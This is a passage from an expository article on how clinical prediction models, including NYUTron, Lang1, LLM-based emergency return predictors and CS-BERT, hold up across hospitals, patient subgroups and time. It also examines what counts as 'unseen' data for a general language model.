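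The paper describes this as generalizing to different sites through local fine-tuning. Under the definition based on mixture weights, however, Brooklyn is no longer a new domain once its patients supply training labels. Brooklyn is a completely new hospital only for a version both pretrained and fine-tuned in Manhattan. For a version pretrained at all sites and fine-tuned in Manhattan, Brooklyn is partly new, because the training data included its notes but not its outcomes.

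The source of the pretraining notes made little difference when there were enough local labels. A model pretrained partly on University of Florida notes reached an AUC of 0.801 after fine-tuning on all the New York labels, compared with 0.799 for NYUTron. With 1,000 labelled notes, NYUTron scored higher, but scores varied a lot between runs. A hospital without the computing power for pretraining could therefore reasonably fine-tune someone else's clinical model, as the paper recommends.

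### Lang1 and its five tasks

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained Lang1 on far more text, combining 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from NYU notes dated 2003 to 2023 with 627 billion tokens from the internet. The main version has one billion parameters.

The five tasks are to predict readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, the patient's burden of chronic disease, and whether an insurer will deny the claim. All the test notes come from 2024, after the training period. The table gives the average AUC over the five tasks.

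| Model | Fine-tuned on NYU labels? | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lang1, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama, 70 billion | Yes, with most parameters fixed | 0.805 |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | No | 0.725 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Yes | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.595 |

The table exaggerates Lang1's advantage over Llama 3.2. Lang1's 0.852 matches its models trained on one task each, but Llama's 0.724 matches a model trained on all five tasks at once. In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Jiang, Oermann and Chen (2025) list scores for Llama models trained on one task each. These did better, averaging 0.826, which is less than three points below Lang1. The general models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are also weak evidence about current ones.

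All these test patients were treated at NYU, and most of the models were trained on labelled NYU notes. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts for patients from a later year at the same hospitals.

### From New York to Boston

The external test uses MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care database that MIMICNotes is drawn from. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Lang1 and Llama 3.2 on labels from either New York or Boston and tested them on the same Boston patients. The table shows the AUCs.

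| Task in Boston | Lang1, New York labels | Lang1, Boston labels | Llama, New York labels | Llama, Boston labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.664 | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.583 |
| Death in hospital | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.773 |
| Length of stay | 0.652 | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.552 |

Comparing models on the same test patients is important for measuring how much performance is lost by moving to a new hospital. Lang1's AUC for readmission was 0.765 in New York and 0.664 in Boston, but a version trained on Boston's own labels did only 1.3 points better on the Boston patients. Most of the ten-point difference must therefore come from something other than training at a different hospital, probably that readmission is harder to predict for the Boston patients, who had all been in intensive care.

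The 1.3 points may still be an underestimate. The New York training set had 362,259 labelled notes and the Boston one about 42,000, so a larger Boston set might have raised the local score. Llama's results show how strongly training set size can offset a shift. Llama did better with New York labels on all three tasks, but when the researchers cut the New York readmission set to the size of the Boston one, the two sets gave similar results.

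The scores are also imprecise. The Boston test set for death has roughly 570 notes and 60 deaths, and the 95% intervals extend almost three points either way. Lang1's results are good evidence that its training carried over to Boston, but they come from only one other hospital, so they can't show how much performance varies between hospitals.

### Above chance in every group

Jiang and colleagues report that Lang1 predicts readmission "above chance across all subgroups" of patients, with moderate variation. In the 2025 version, performance was best for patients aged 10 to 15 and worst for those aged 85 to 90. It was better for women than for men, and better in Brooklyn than in Queens. Among racial groups, it was highest for Middle Eastern or North African patients and lowest for Asian Indian patients. That version shows the groups' scores only in charts, so there is no stated worst-group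 AUC to compare with the 0.664 from Boston.

A model with an AUC of 0.90 for younger patients and 0.55 for older ones would be above chance in both groups, but of little use for ranking the older patients by risk. A model with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.78 would also be above chance in both. Requiring either a small gap between groups or a high worst-group score would rule out the first model. The worst-group score is more informative, because a model with AUCs of 0.56 and 0.55 also has a small gap despite performing poorly in both groups.

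"All subgroups" also excludes groups so small that every patient in them had the same outcome, since an AUC requires at least one patient who returned and one who didn't. These groups have the fewest examples for a model to learn from.

The breakdown by patient group uses New York patients, while the Boston test gives only overall scores, so the results don't show how well Lang1 works for each group at a new hospital. Its average score could drop only slightly in Boston even if it did much worse there for patients over 85.

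### Emergency visits at two centres

A study can include two hospitals without testing transfer between them. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients sent home from an emergency department would return and be admitted within nine days. They used visits to Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

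The method uses a language model twice, without changing its parameters. The model first summarizes how ill the patient was, based on the notes and the structured record, and then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the patient will return and be admitted. The probabilities it assigns to those two answers give the predicted risk. The prompt can include up to three earlier patients with each outcome, from the same centre, whose records resemble the new patient's.

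| | Weill Cornell | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in the sample | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Returns with admission | 1,247 | 106 |
| AUC of logistic regression, trained locally | 0.691 | 0.799 |
| AUC of CatBoost (decision trees), trained locally | 0.723 | 0.720 |
| AUC of Qwen3-8B, best setting | 0.713 | 0.730 |
| AUC of the best commercial model | 0.746 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.789 (GPT-5 mini) |

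Liu and colleagues trained the logistic regression and CatBoost models separately at each centre, so although they call the Vanderbilt results external validation, no model trained at one centre was tested at the other. They did not train the language models at either centre, and the commercial ones differed because the hospitals had approved different products. The study tests whether the language models' advantage over locally trained models appears at a second centre, which is a useful question but not domain generalization. A test of domain generalization would train CatBoost at Weill Cornell and apply it unchanged at Vanderbilt, much as the SHAC competition did with Boston and Washington notes.

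Gemini beat CatBoost by 2.3 points in New York, but the advantage did not reappear at Vanderbilt, where GPT-5 mini scored one point lower than logistic regression, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt's structured records already contain most of the useful information. This is plausible, but the change of language model and the small number of returns could also explain the result. Even in New York, Gemini beat CatBoost only when the prompt included example local patients with their outcomes. Without them, its AUC was 0.703, lower than CatBoost's.

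The study also reports a score for each group, which Lang1's group analysis lacks. It splits the New York patients by the Elixhauser index, which summarizes their other illnesses.

| Model | Index of zero or below | Index above zero | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, three examples per outcome | 0.727 | 0.701 | 0.026 |
| CatBoost | 0.709 | 0.671 | 0.038 |
| Logistic regression | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.002 |

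All three models perform better than chance in both groups. Logistic regression has the smallest gap between groups but also the lowest worst-group score, so choosing it for its small gap would give both groups worse predictions. Gemini's overall AUC of 0.746 is higher than its AUC in either group because it also includes comparisons of patients from different groups, which are easier when the groups differ in risk. The overall AUC therefore overstates how well the model ranks patients with a similar burden of illness.

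### Shifts that did little harm

Some models perform as well at a new hospital as at the one where they were trained. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, trained a model called CS-BERT to identify the procedures performed from heart surgeons' reports. The training reports came only from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus. Without further training, the model had an F1 of 0.924 at Fairview and 0.887 at Hillcrest, two sister hospitals, compared with 0.886 at the main campus.

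The hospitals differed, with bypass operations making up about 46% of cases at the sister hospitals and 35% at the main campus, and some surgeons working only at the sister hospitals. But identifying the operation was probably easier to transfer between hospitals than predicting readmission, because the report usually describes the operation. Whether a patient returns depends on what happens after the note is written, including the care available at home.

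The test at the sister hospitals also covered only procedures that occur in more than 5% of cases, because there were too few rarer ones to test. At the main campus, the average F1 was 0.842 for the common procedures and 0.297 for the rarer ones. The result therefore shows only that the model's strong performance on common procedures carried over to the sister hospitals.

A change in definitions reduced performance more than a change of hospital. Lee and colleagues held out each version of the registry in turn and trained on the others. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.985 on the newest version and 0.632 on the oldest. They attribute the drop to new surgical techniques and to a later decision to record aortic root operations separately from valve operations. Because of that decision, the same report can require a different label, so the shift is partly posterior drift.

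Koh and colleagues found similar cases outside medicine when they assembled WILDS. They left out some Amazon and Yelp review datasets because the shifts in them did little harm. A model trained on reviews from earlier years predicted star ratings in later years with only a small loss of accuracy. People may describe a disappointing meal or product in much the same words from one year to the next. Koh and colleagues chose the shifts in WILDS partly because those shifts lowered performance, so the benchmark's typical drop is not an estimate of the drop in an average new domain.

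### What "unseen" means for a general model

With a general language model, outsiders often can't check whether the training data included notes from a test hospital. Jiang and colleagues list the pretraining data of Llama 3.2 as an "unnamed public mix" of nine trillion tokens. Hospital notes are private, so the mix is unlikely to contain a large collection of them. But researchers have shared MIMIC-III widely, and excerpts could have reached the web through papers or code. The Florida model that matched NYUTron had MIMIC-III notes in its pretraining data. Its developers disclosed this, so readers can tell that the Boston hospital those notes came from would not be an unseen test site.

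Such exposure could make a shift look smaller than it is. If Llama was pretrained on Boston notes, the version fine-tuned on New York labels would already have learned the Boston hospital's abbreviations and templates, just as NYUTron benefited from pretraining on all four hospitals. Llama's AUCs in Boston before fine-tuning were between 0.427 and 0.548, so there is no sign that it had memorized those patients' outcomes. But it could still have learned the notes' wording, which might help only after fine-tuning.

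A model's training text may cover a medical pattern even if it includes no data from the hospital where the model is tested. Without any NYU labels, DeepSeek R1 predicted death there with an AUC of 0.942, but its AUCs on the other four tasks were between 0.604 and 0.711. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signs of approaching death appear often in published research and case reports. If so, the high score reflects training text about similar patients elsewhere. The death predictions are useful to a hospital, but they give little reason to expect equal success with insurance denials, which depend on local rules that few people write about.

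A general model's training data almost certainly includes some text about every broad age, sex or racial group of patients, so a claim that such a group is "unseen" is hard to defend. But the group's share of that data is unknown, and without it nobody can tell whether a low score for the group comes from too few examples or from harder cases. Developers do know which groups are in their fine-tuning data, and can at least report those.

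Even when the training data are known, "unseen" can refer to the note, the patient or the hospital. Lang1's 2024 test notes were new, but some of the patients had been treated at NYU before. When Jiang and colleagues removed those patients from the readmission test, the AUC rose slightly, from 0.765 to 0.770. This is some evidence that the model was not relying on memorized information about individual patients. However, the returning patients were on average 13 years older than the others, so removing them also changed the mix of ages, which could also have affected the AUC.

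A hospital can test a commercial model on private notes written after the model's release, which can't have been in its training data. The emergency study covers visits from January 2022 to August 2025, and both commercial models came out in 2025, so for most of those visits the dates alone can't rule out that the models were trained on the notes. Using only later notes would ensure that the text is new to the model, but the model might still have been trained on older notes from the same hospital.
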